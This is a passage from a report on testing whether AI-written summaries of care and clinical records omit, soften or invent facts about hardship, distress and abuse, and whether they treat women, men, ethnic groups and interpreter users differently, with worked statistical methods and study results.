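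Repetition may matter less in practice than it does in this example. Lin and colleagues tested how well simple features of hospital notes predicted what doctors had put in their summaries. Given one sentence whose content the doctor used and one whose content the doctor did not, choosing the more repeated sentence would identify the used one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model labelled which content the doctors had used, and the content that models include in summaries may differ from what doctors include. A council would have to measure the effect of repetition in its own files.

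Matching can also hide a serious loss. People often speak hesitantly about abuse, so a reviewer who compares these disclosures only with other hesitant remarks may find that models drop both equally often. But if models drop the disclosures because of the hesitation, the loss is just as serious even though the reviewer can now explain it.

### Possible causes of selective loss

If a gap remains after matching on severity, it could have several explanations. Most of the evidence for them is indirect, but a service can test each one by changing one feature of the record or prompt and keeping everything else the same.

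A model could drop hardship facts because of their position if they tend to come late in a long record, for instance in a social worker's note near the end of a hospital stay. In Lin and colleagues' data, guessing the doctors' choices from a sentence's position was right about 54% of the time, while a simple program that looked only at the words in each sentence was right 77% of the time. So a sentence's content probably affected the doctors' choices much more than its position did. To test a model, a reviewer can move the same sentence to the start, middle and end of a record. She should check the results by hand, because automatic checkers can also have a position bias. The reviewing models in Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes were more likely to uphold an error near the start of a note than one near the end.

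If a file has twelve critical facts and the length limit leaves room for eight, the summary must omit four, and a model trained on medical summaries might omit the social ones. We lack evidence that shorter notes lose more social facts. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which emergency notes became shorter with an AI scribe, and points out that this could mean either greater efficiency or lost content. To test the effect of length, a reviewer could ask for summaries of 100, 200 and 400 words. If the gap in omission rates between social and other facts shrinks as the limit rises, the limit is at least part of the cause.

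The prompt may name the wrong reader, or none. A summary "for the ward doctor" could properly leave out rent arrears that a summary "for the manager deciding on care and support" should keep. Professionals seem to differ in what they want from a summary. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small study, psychologists and physicians gave AI-written notes similar marks for overall quality, but the psychologists rated them lower for succinctness than the physicians did. The researchers suggest that psychologists may care more about keeping psychosocial context, which shorter notes can lose. Changing the named reader takes almost no work, so it is a sensible first experiment.

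Indirect wording is a more likely cause, because people seldom describe hardship in the terms an assessor would use. *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* (2026) notes that clinicians often record a patient's difficulty with health information as indirect remarks throughout their notes. Someone who is short of food may say only that it was "toast again". A model has to infer the hardship before it can recognise that the remark matters.

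Models can handle some everyday language well, but their wording can also overstate what happened. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician who had asked whether a patient could hear any voices was pleased that the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The researchers caution that this wording may imply a more explicit assessment than took place. Notes can also leave out doubt. Fox and colleagues searched scribe notes for plans or possibilities written up as done or definite and found 552 candidates, though only 25 survived their strict review. In one case, a doctor had offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

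A reviewer can test the effect of wording with pairs of records that differ in a single remark, such as "I suppose he might have pushed me" in one and "he pushed me" in the other. If the model keeps the second remark far more often, wording is one cause of the omissions.

Caution about sensitive subjects is another possible cause. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training might also lead a model to leave suicide or violence out of a summary. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models replied to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk in the replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, along with refusal to engage. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced both the risk and the refusals.

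The study concerned replies, and summaries may not fail in the same way. But the distinction between refusal and inattention is still useful, because staff will notice if a model refuses to summarise a file and can read it themselves, whereas they probably won't notice if a fluent summary omits only the disclosure.

*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports that a model identified a safety concern in 9 of 10 interviews, compared with 3 of 6 for clinicians, but obtained further detail about only 3 of the 9. In six interviews, the patient disclosed something and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. One patient said that she sometimes got tired of everything but was not going to do anything, and the model next asked about her concentration. When a patient deflected in a similar way with a clinician, the clinician asked about it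 over six consecutive turns. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that a model writing a summary could also mention a risk and leave out the details a professional needs to judge it.

### What direct evidence there is

There is little evidence on whether model-written notes omit hardship, distress or abuse more often than other facts. None of the studies described here reports what share of these facts in a set of records was included in the summaries.

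The largest study, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,302 notes of annual check-ups in Massachusetts. About a quarter came from visits with an AI scribe. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without one in the previous year. GPT-4o scored each note from 0 to 10 on six groups of psychiatric symptoms.

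| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 |
| Negative emotions, such as fear and loss | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Movement and sensation | 2.33 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis, antidepressant or mental health referral | 14% | 17% | 17% |

The AI-written notes had the highest scores for all six groups of symptoms, so this result shows no sign that the AI scribes filter out distress. Length alone does not explain the result, because the human scribes' notes were longer and scored lower. However, the scores for movement and sensation rose more than those for negative emotions. The AI scribes apparently recorded more symptoms of every sort, not emotional ones in particular.

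This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary low mood, but it doesn't show whether notes keep what patients say, because Castro and colleagues compared notes with other notes and had no recordings of what each patient had said. The study also has little bearing on suicidal thoughts, because the patients were mostly well. Only 5% scored 10 or more on a standard depression questionnaire, a common threshold for further assessment.

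After adjustment for differences between patients, visits with an AI scribe had 17% lower odds of a depression diagnosis or treatment than visits without one in the same period, even though their notes recorded more symptoms. Castro and colleagues suggest that automatic notes may make doctors less likely to act, but they could not rule out that other differences between clinicians who used scribes and those who did not explain the result.

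Fox and colleagues audited commercial scribes and listed what went missing. They sorted most of their 618 verified errors into 17 groups, none of which concerns money, housing, distress or abuse. The closest is a group of 16 findings about time off work. In one, a doctor told a patient to stay away from work until the problem was resolved, but the plan in the note left this out.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the scribes kept the hardship facts. The consultations were simulated and may have contained few such facts. The searches were also designed around types of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, rather than subjects. The many errors the audit found about allergies and medicines don't show how often hardship is omitted, because doctors ask about allergies directly and expect a short answer, and people seldom reveal abuse that way.

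A Dutch hospital's evaluation also leaves it unclear whether the model omitted social circumstances. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers gave 20 of the model's summaries (6.8%) a completeness score of 2 or less out of 5. Ten of these lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan. Social circumstances were not among the frequently missing items, but this could mean that the summaries included them or that the reviewers did not expect them.

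Common evaluation methods may not detect whether hardship and distress are dropped. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) looked at six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use. None made a structured comparison of AI-written and human-written notes to check whether the patient's story was preserved. Ekstrom also points out that a widely used scale for rating notes does not measure whether they preserve psychosocial context, so a scribe could score well on this scale with notes that never mention a patient's life at home. Ekstrom chose the six evaluations as illustrations, so other studies may have made this comparison.

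According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), University of Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 articles, 13 of them empirical, and found that AI-written notes omit the social side of a consultation, including the patient's concerns and experience of illness. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, so their conclusion is plausible but better treated as a hypothesis to test.

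Evidence from social care is mostly interviews and small trials. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils, whose views on the accuracy of AI transcription tools varied widely. Social Work Today quotes a social worker whose tool had reported suicidal thoughts that the client never expressed. Koeszegi (2026) describes a trial in Austrian nursing homes, where a model summarised 40 real conversations between residents and care workers. Every summary contained some useful information and some that was wrong or irrelevant. These accounts are about what the tools added, so they cannot show whether the tools left out hardship.

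Among the 100 GPT-4 emergency summaries described earlier, one omitted a possible overdose and another a suspicious injury. These two cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many such facts the 100 records contained. Rickman's study of care records found that models omitted or softened women's needs more often than men's, but that finding compares groups of people, not kinds of fact.

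Some hardship never reaches the record. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, participants had noticed patients hesitating to disclose sensitive information while a scribe was in use. The Edinburgh review raises the same concern about domestic violence, substance use and mental health, and suggests that clinicians may need to offer to turn the scribe off. A summariser could keep every recorded fact about abuse even where being recorded had discouraged people from mentioning it.

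### Searching separately for social needs

While the evidence is this limited, a service can add a second check that looks only for hardship. The check can use an extractor, a program that lists certain kinds of facts found in a record. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes one that Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses to find patients who need practical help. The system searches the coded fields and free text of a patient's record for needs in 22 social and behavioural areas, then matches them to local services. Social workers review the assessments and matches before any recommendation reaches a patient.

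The hospital built this system to arrange help and not to check summaries, but a service could use the same kind of tool as a cross-check:

1. The extractor lists the needs in the source record and quotes the sentence that supports each one.
2. It makes a second list from the summary alone.
3. A program compares the lists. A need that appears only in the first list may be an omission, and one that appears only in the second may be an invention.
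4. A practitioner reads the quoted sentences and corrects the summary if necessary.

For the flawed summary of Mrs Bell's notes, the meals she cannot afford should appear in the first list but not the second. The manager would then see the sentence from the notes. Her remark about seeing no point in going on might not count as a social need, so the service should make sure the list also covers suicidal thoughts and abuse. The comparison would also have caught the false mention of suicidal thoughts that the social worker's transcription tool added.

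The extractor has to read the free text, because most of this information is there. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* describes a model that looked for 13 kinds of social information in clinical notes. It found at least one kind for 95.8% of patients, while the diagnosis codes in the same hospital's records captured at least one for only 2.8%. The first figure covers more than hardship, since the 13 kinds include marital status, occupation and smoking.

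The French model was good at finding living conditions, jobs and alcohol use but weaker on housing, income and employment status, the subjects a hardship check most needs. The researchers attribute the weaker results to scarce training examples and highly varied wording. The model was small by current standards, and a newer one may well do better. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* points out that fixed rules tend to miss many cases, so a keyword list is unlikely to be an adequate substitute. For example, a search for "food bank" would miss hardship recorded only as "toast again".

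Suppose that summaries omit 28 of every 100 hardship facts, as in the council example, and that an extractor finds 80% of hardship facts. If their errors were independent, the extractor would catch about 22 of the 28 omitted facts and miss the other 6. The real result would probably be worse, because an indirect remark that the summariser misses is also hard for the extractor to detect. Using a different model for each task may help. The service should also measure the extractor's detection rate on facts that summaries have omitted, because its rate on all hardship facts would include many easy ones.

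Old problems will cause some false alarms. A twenty-year care file may mention a period of homelessness that ended long ago, and a good summary could leave it out. The extractor should give the date of each need it finds, so the practitioner can tell a past eviction from one due next week.

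## Testing whether some people lose more than others

A model that treats every kind of fact alike might still omit more when the record is about a woman or someone who speaks through an interpreter. An overall coverage score would not reveal this, and CARE's guarantee does not extend to subgroups. Comparing summaries of real women's and men's records is not enough either, because the two groups may have different illnesses and different notes.

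The usual solution is a counterfactual pair. The tester changes one personal attribute in a record, has the model summarise both versions, and compares the summaries. If the notes on Mrs Bell are changed to describe Mr Bell, with the same falls and skipped meals, both summaries should give the manager the same facts.

### The formal basis

Rickman takes the definition behind this test from a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues on counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person if its output would be the same in a world where only the protected attribute was different:

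P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here A is the attribute (such as gender), X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the model's output. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual gender is a, but on the right the tester has set it to a′.

The equation compares probabilities, not single outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can summarise the same record differently each time. A difference between one pair of summaries therefore does not prove bias. Kusner and colleagues also had simpler outputs in mind, such as insurance premiums. Two summaries can convey the same facts even if every sentence differs, so the tester has to decide what to compare.

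Swapping words is a narrower test than the definition calls for. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that the definition assumes a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, while a swap tests only whether the language model reacts to the changed text. If Mrs Bell had been a man, her social worker might have written different notes. Any bias in the notes stays in both versions, so the test cannot detect it.

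### How Rickman built the pairs

Rickman started with records of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. Their assessments include a "pen portrait", in which a social worker describes the person's needs in free text. Of these portraits, 2,030 were at least 200 words long. Rickman then removed near-duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words, and any that would no longer describe a comparable situation if the pronouns were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

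Llama 3 first copied out each remaining text with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then swapped the gender in the corrected copy. Making the corrections first kept them from introducing differences between the two versions. Rickman used a program to count the sentences in both versions and the words in each sentence, ignoring gendered words such as "man", and discarded any pair whose counts did not match. This left 617 pairs, 361 from records about women and 256 from records about men. The check could miss a word that Llama 3 had replaced with another, although Rickman reports that the theme words counted later appeared equally often in both versions.

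Four models summarised every version. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model worked at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. The total is:

617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs, or 3,702 for each model. LSE's press release mistakenly refers to 29,616 pairs, and Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* repeats the error.

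### Sentiment, themes and single words

Rickman first compared sentiment, which is how positive or negative a trained program rates a text. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman tested three such programs on the paired source texts. One, based on the DistilBERT model, gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the same text. Rickman rejected it because it could have shown a gender gap between equivalent summaries. An LLM judge used to compare groups needs the same check.

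The other two programs, Regard and SiEBERT, passed. Rickman used a regression that allowed for differences between records and found the following gaps on scales from 0 to 1. A gap above zero means the women's summaries were more positive.

| Model | Regard: women minus men | SiEBERT: women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069 | 0.0420 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 (not significant) | −0.0055 (not significant) |
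| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 |
| BART | −0.0036 (not significant) | 0.0094 |

Only Gemma's summaries were significantly more positive about women on both measures. SiEBERT labels each sentence as positive or negative, so its gap for Gemma is roughly four sentences in a hundred. A more positive summary may not help a woman if it is positive because it says less about her illnesses. But sentiment is a crude measure. The two programs' scores correlated at only 0.09, and longer summaries scored as more positive on one program but more negative on the other.

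Rickman next drew up lists of words for four themes and counted how often they appeared in the summaries.

| Theme | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

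Gemma used 4.7% more physical health words, 8.1% more mental health words and 9.9% more words about appearance for men than for women. All three gaps were statistically significant in chi-squared tests adjusted for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 had no significant gap. BART, one of the older models, used more subjective words, such as "dirty" or "rude", for men than for women.

Gemma's gender gaps are fairly small in any one summary. Across 3,702 pairs of summaries, it used 674 more physical health words for men, or about one extra word in every five or six summaries of men. The chi-squared tests probably also overstate the evidence for these gaps slightly, because they treat every word as independent even though each record contributed six summaries for each gender.

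For single words, Rickman set a stricter standard. A word counted only if it passed both a test on the totals and a regression that compared the two versions of each record. Thirty-four words passed for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. These are some of Gemma's:

| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
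| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" tops the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. That opening uses words that could have conveyed a fact. If such openings were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be largest in shorter summaries. Rickman found no sign that length changed the gender gap in sentiment, but that test combined all four models and did not cover health words.

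Both "able" and "unable" were more common for men, so the word counts do not simply show men described as less capable. Rickman quotes pairs with a more striking difference. In one, a man of 84 who lives alone has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The summary for the woman with the same notes reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Randomness in a model's output would make some pairs differ like this even without bias, so the totals are better evidence than any example.

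Omission is a much better explanation than invention for why Gemma mentioned more illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where the term was absent from the source text, 11 of them about women. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 fictional case notes, and again found a gap between men and women for Gemma but not for Llama 3.

### What the word counts miss

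A word count cannot distinguish omission from softening. When Gemma replaced a woman's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 with "health complications", the count of health words fell, much as it would have if the summary had omitted the illnesses. Mentioning the same illness twice raises the count without telling the reader anything new. The 4.7% gap is therefore not an omission rate. It also gives a missing dementia diagnosis the same weight as a missing mention of a rash.

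The study excluded domestic violence, which is among the most serious things a care record can contain, so it doesn't show how models summarise it. It also limited texts to 500 words, partly because the computer on which Rickman had to keep the confidential records had limited memory. Rickman sees no compelling reason to think that longer texts would change the gendered language. That may be right about wording, but a model that has to leave out most of a long file has many more chances to omit different things for men and women.

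Rickman also did not measure care decisions, so the study cannot show that any woman received less help. The models tested were small even for 2024: Gemma had 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 had 8 billion. Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already current, and Technology Magazine adds that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. The reply is fair, but the release of newer versions is not evidence that the gap has closed.

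The study also doesn't show what councils' tools do now, because it is unclear which models councils use, as LSE acknowledges in its own press release. Technology Magazine nevertheless reports that the systems used by more than half of England's local authorities are underplaying women's health concerns. A council using Llama 3 might have no gap, and one using a model that nobody has tested can't know whether it has one. Two models of the same generation differed, which is a good reason to test the actual product.

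### Comparing facts instead of words

A service can keep Rickman's pairs and replace the word counts with fact lists:

1. List and grade the facts in each record, make the second version, and confirm that every listed fact appears in both.
2. Summarise both versions with the service's own model, prompt and length limit.
3. Replace names, pronouns and other clues to the attribute in the summaries, so that the reviewer does not know which version she is reading.
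4. Mark each critical fact as fully conveyed, partly conveyed or absent.
5. Compare the two summaries of each record, and only then add up the results.

Suppose a council does this with 200 records and tracks one critical fact in each. It counts the fact as kept only if the summary conveys it in full.

| | Kept in the woman's summary | Lost from the woman's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the man's summary | 150 | 21 |
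| Lost from the man's summary | 9 | 20 |

The model kept 171 of 200 facts for men (85.5%) and 159 of 200 for women (79.5%). McNemar's test ignores the 170 records where the two summaries agree, because they give no evidence of which gender does worse. In the other 30, the model omitted the fact from the woman's summary 21 times and from the man's 9 times. If gender made no difference, each omission would be equally likely to fall on either, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals would give about 11%, and the council might wrongly dismiss the gap as chance.

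The coin-toss calculation assumes that the records are independent. Facts from the same record may be kept or lost together, so if the council followed five facts in each record, it would need a method that allows for this. It should also report different kinds of fact separately, since opposite gaps can cancel out in a combined total. For example, BART used similar numbers of mental health words for both genders, but it used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

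### Separating bias from randomness

Some auditors report only how often the output changes when the attribute changes. This rate is hard to interpret because the output can also change when the input stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a model the same 16 invented medical cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, two runs of the same case differed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

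*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Readers can't tell how many of those changes are due to gender unless they know how often each model changes its decisions when the gender stays the same.

Even with that baseline, counting changes is a weak test. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a simple relationship for any yes-or-no outcome:

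expected disagreement between versions = average disagreement within each version + δ²

Here δ is how much the attribute changes the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model keeps a fact in 80% of its summaries of the man's version and 70% of its summaries of the woman's. Two summaries of the man's version would disagree about the fact 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and two summaries of the woman's version 42% of the time, an average of 37%. A summary of the man's version and a summary of the woman's would disagree 38% of the time. The woman's summary is ten percentage points less likely to include the fact, but the disagreement rate is only one point higher than the average for two summaries of the same version.

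The gap is much easier to see from the direction of the disagreements. The fact would survive only in the man's summary 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3), and only in the woman's 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2). McNemar's test compares these two numbers, so if there are plenty of records, one summary of each version is enough to test for an overall gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that at a disagreement rate of 8.7%, a tester would need about 289 cases to expect 25 disagreements, a target they offer only as an illustration.

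Claims about a single record require repeated runs. If a manager wants to know whether the model treats Mrs Bell's notes differently from Mr Bell's, the tester should summarise each version perhaps ten or twenty times and compare how often each critical fact appears in the summaries. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the versions in random order, because a supplier may update its model partway through.

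Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the likeliest next word, can reduce the randomness. This ended the disagreements for three of the four small models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not for a model they reached through an outside provider. Testing at temperature 0 can also give a misleading result if the live system uses a different setting, so a service should run the test at the settings it uses in practice.

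### Attributes that are hard to swap

Gender is one of the easier attributes to change, but replacing "Mrs Jean Bell" with "Mr John Bell" also changes the name, which can suggest age, class or ethnicity. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, therefore includes separate swaps for gender and name. One changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women. If the name swap changes the output as often as the gender swap, the model may be reacting to any new name.

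Testing for differences by ethnicity requires more than two versions of each record. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes making 12 versions of each emergency record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. The researchers compared the racial groups with a Friedman test, which ranks the versions of each record and checks whether some groups consistently rank higher. The same test would suit coverage scores. Adding "Black" or "Asian" to a record is still an imperfect method, because real files also reveal ethnicity through names, addresses and the way staff write. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a model may be unaffected by an explicit label but still influenced by such clues.

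Swapping some attributes changes the facts of a case or what they mean. Two falls in a month mean something different at 84 than at 34. In an asylum claim, a new nationality may change whether the person is in danger. A disability is often the reason for a care assessment, so removing it would remove the need being assessed. A tester can sometimes avoid this by adding a detail that has no bearing on the listed facts. For example, she could add to one version of Mrs Bell's notes that Mrs Bell has been deaf since childhood, add a neutral sentence of equal length to the other, and check whether the summaries mention the falls and the skipped meals equally often.

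Domestic violence records need a different approach from swapping the person's gender. A service could take real records of abuse from women and men, match them on severity, duration and how directly the person described the abuse, and compare how much of that information the summaries keep. Unlike a swap, this can't rule out that other differences between the records explain the result.

Tests should cover more attributes than those listed in equality law. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit of triage decisions that used patients' outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. The audit found harmful changes linked to psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. It examined decisions rather than summaries, but people with these histories make up much of the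 caseload in social care and safeguarding.

### Results for other groups and later models

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024, and 22 had found bias. The researchers caution that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Most of the 24 were also about tasks other than summarising, such as diagnosis or writing recommendation letters, and a model that is biased in one task may not be biased in another.

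The largest later study of summaries found almost no bias. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, worked with the Dutch benefits agency UWV and used 70 short requests for things like welfare, a visa or a mortgage, each with arguments for and against. They varied the person's age, gender and background, in English and Dutch, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o write the summaries. After masking words that revealed the person's identity, they had a model decide each request from the summary alone. Gender and background had no significant effect on the decisions. Age had one only with GPT-3.5 in English, and Huijzer and Chen think it could be due to chance.

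The same two models did show bias when they decided from the full text, generally favouring women, younger people and African Americans, so a model that summarises fairly can still make biased decisions. But the summary test may have been too easy to reveal lost facts. The requests averaged 120 words, so a summary had little to leave out. The models were also more than 95% sure of a yes or a no for most of the requests when they decided from the full texts. If they were as sure when they decided from the summaries, losing one argument would rarely have changed the answer.

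Results for news articles are similar. *HALF* (2025) describes a benchmark by Steen and Markert with 683 pairs of articles that differ only in people's gender. According to Huijzer and Chen, Steen and Markert found gender bias mainly in the content models invented, while the models' choice of what to include was mostly neutral. The version in *HALF* uses one-sentence summaries, which are too short to test whether models keep a care need.

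The life-story study, *Whose Story Gets Told?*, found more differences. Three small open models from 2024 each summarised 154 interviews with Black and white Americans five times. One model, Qwen, produced summaries that scored lower on similarity in meaning to the original interviews for Black men than for any other group. The interviews themselves may explain part of this gap, since each person told a different story. The researchers therefore compared summaries of the same interview with and without a sentence in the prompt stating the person's race and gender. When the prompt identified a man as Black, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values.

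Three psychology researchers also read eight of those interviews in full. For all three models, they rated the summaries of women's interviews as more accurate than those of men's, by 3.54 to 2.71 out of 4 for one version of Llama. Any disadvantage there fell on men, the opposite of Rickman's result for Gemma, but four women and four men are far too few to settle this. The readers also noticed serious omissions. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. The study can't show whether such omissions were more common in some groups, because the questions about omissions had to be discarded after the readers misunderstood which part of the interview the models were summarising.

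All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. None of the studies compares summaries by disability or migration status, and only Rickman's used real care records. The results are also mixed, so a service cannot assume that a new model is fair, or that any bias will disadvantage women.

### When the loss begins with speech

An AI scribe has to recognise speech before it can summarise it, and it may lose facts at that stage when it recognises a person's speech poorly. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites an older study in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites a more recent argument that errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published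 evaluations of AI scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments, so they would have missed much of this disparity.

van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, studied 12 Dutch GPs who tried a scribe. In interviews, the GPs reported that its summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or when several people took part. The researchers did not measure this difference.

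In the most direct test, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five appointments in Spanish and English and had the interpreter make 20 deliberate errors, nine of them omissions. One commercial AI scribe repeated six of the omissions in its notes, and another repeated seven. When a patient said in Spanish that he did not hear well and had ringing in one ear, the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then recorded "no other hearing problems", which is worse than leaving the problem out. If such false denials are not counted as omissions, the totals fall to four and six.

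The scribes could have avoided these losses, because the recordings contained the original Spanish. One scribe correctly noted a child's wheezing, which the interpreter had left out. But the two scribes reproduced eight and ten of the ten errors in the patient's words, compared with three and two of the ten in the clinician's. The numbers are small, the scenes were scripted, the products date from August 2025, and there was no comparison with patients who needed no interpreter.

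Swapping words in a transcript cannot reveal any of this, because the fact is lost before the transcript exists. A service that uses a scribe could instead have actors perform the same script in fluent English, with a strong accent, with a speech impairment and through an interpreter. The reviewer would then check every note against the script.

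## Testing whether a gap changes the decision and whether the reader notices

A summary can omit a fact without changing what happens to the person. The manager may have enough other reasons to help Mrs Bell, or may notice the gap and open the notes. To find out, a tester has to give summaries to people who make this kind of decision and compare their decisions.

### Comparing decisions with and without the fact

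The experiment works as follows:

1. The tester collects cases that each contain a known critical fact. For each case she prepares a complete summary and a copy with every trace of that fact removed.
2. She recruits people who make this decision at work. For each case, she assigns them at random to read the full record, the complete summary or the incomplete one. Nobody sees two versions of the same case.
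3. She asks everyone the same question with fixed answers, such as "Should we arrange food for Mrs Bell this week?"
4. She compares the answers across the three groups.

The difference between the two summary groups shows the effect of the missing fact. The difference between the full-record group and the complete-summary group shows whether summarising changes decisions even when every critical fact survives, perhaps because a summary gives a remark less emphasis. People who read the full record can overlook the fact too, so their decisions can't serve as the right answer. A fourth group could read a summary that omits only Mrs Bell's years in the choir, to check whether removing an irrelevant sentence also changes the decision.

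The tester should use invented or old anonymised cases, so that nobody's care depends on the result, and should not warn participants about the gaps. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) took this approach with 46 physicians. The invitations described an evaluation of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some of its answers and citations were wrong.

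The simplest result to calculate is the change rate:

change rate = share of reader pairs, one from each summary group, who decide differently

Comparing one manager's decision from each group overstates the effect of the omission, because managers often disagree even when they have read the same text. Suppose that 80% of managers who read the complete summary would arrange food this week, compared with 40% of those who read the summary without the skipped meals. If the tester picks one manager at random from each group, the two will disagree 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). But two managers who read the complete summary will disagree 32% of the time, and two who read the incomplete one will disagree 48% of the time. The average of these two rates, 40%, is the ordinary level of disagreement. Subtracting it from the 56% change rate leaves an effect of 16 percentage points.

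Those 16 points show that the omission had an effect, but they understate its size. The 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the difference between 80% and 40%, by a relationship that Bellibatlu and colleagues derived for counterfactual pairs. The figure to report is the 40-point difference, which means that out of every 100 people in Mrs Bell's position, 40 fewer would get food this week.

Fifty managers in each group would be enough to detect an effect this large. The tester would need about 290 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. Each manager can judge several cases, but the analysis then has to allow for some managers being more cautious than others.

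The same design can test softening if one group reads "a history of falls" instead of "two falls in the bath in the past month". Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that four older models changed the overall sentiment of a text in 21.86% of their summaries. Depending on the model, 9% to 13% of news interview summaries turned a negative text neutral, though nearly as many did the reverse. Alessa and colleagues assume, from earlier research on framing, that such changes affect readers' decisions, and this experiment would test that assumption.

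### The closest studies

None of the studies below measured whether an omission changed a real decision about someone's care, treatment or protection.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) has the closest design, but it concerns finance and a model makes the decisions. The model rates the outlook in a financial text, and then in its summary, as negative, neutral or positive. It rates each version three times, and the researchers average the results. Their "decision flip rate" is the share of documents for which the most likely rating changes. They also measure smaller shifts, such as a fall in confidence from 90% to 60%, which would not flip the decision but might matter in a closer case. A council could use this method to screen hundreds of facts cheaply and then test the most influential ones on managers. It would need the second step because a fact that would alarm a social worker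 may not affect a model's judgement. MED-OMIT's simulated diagnoses have the same limitation.

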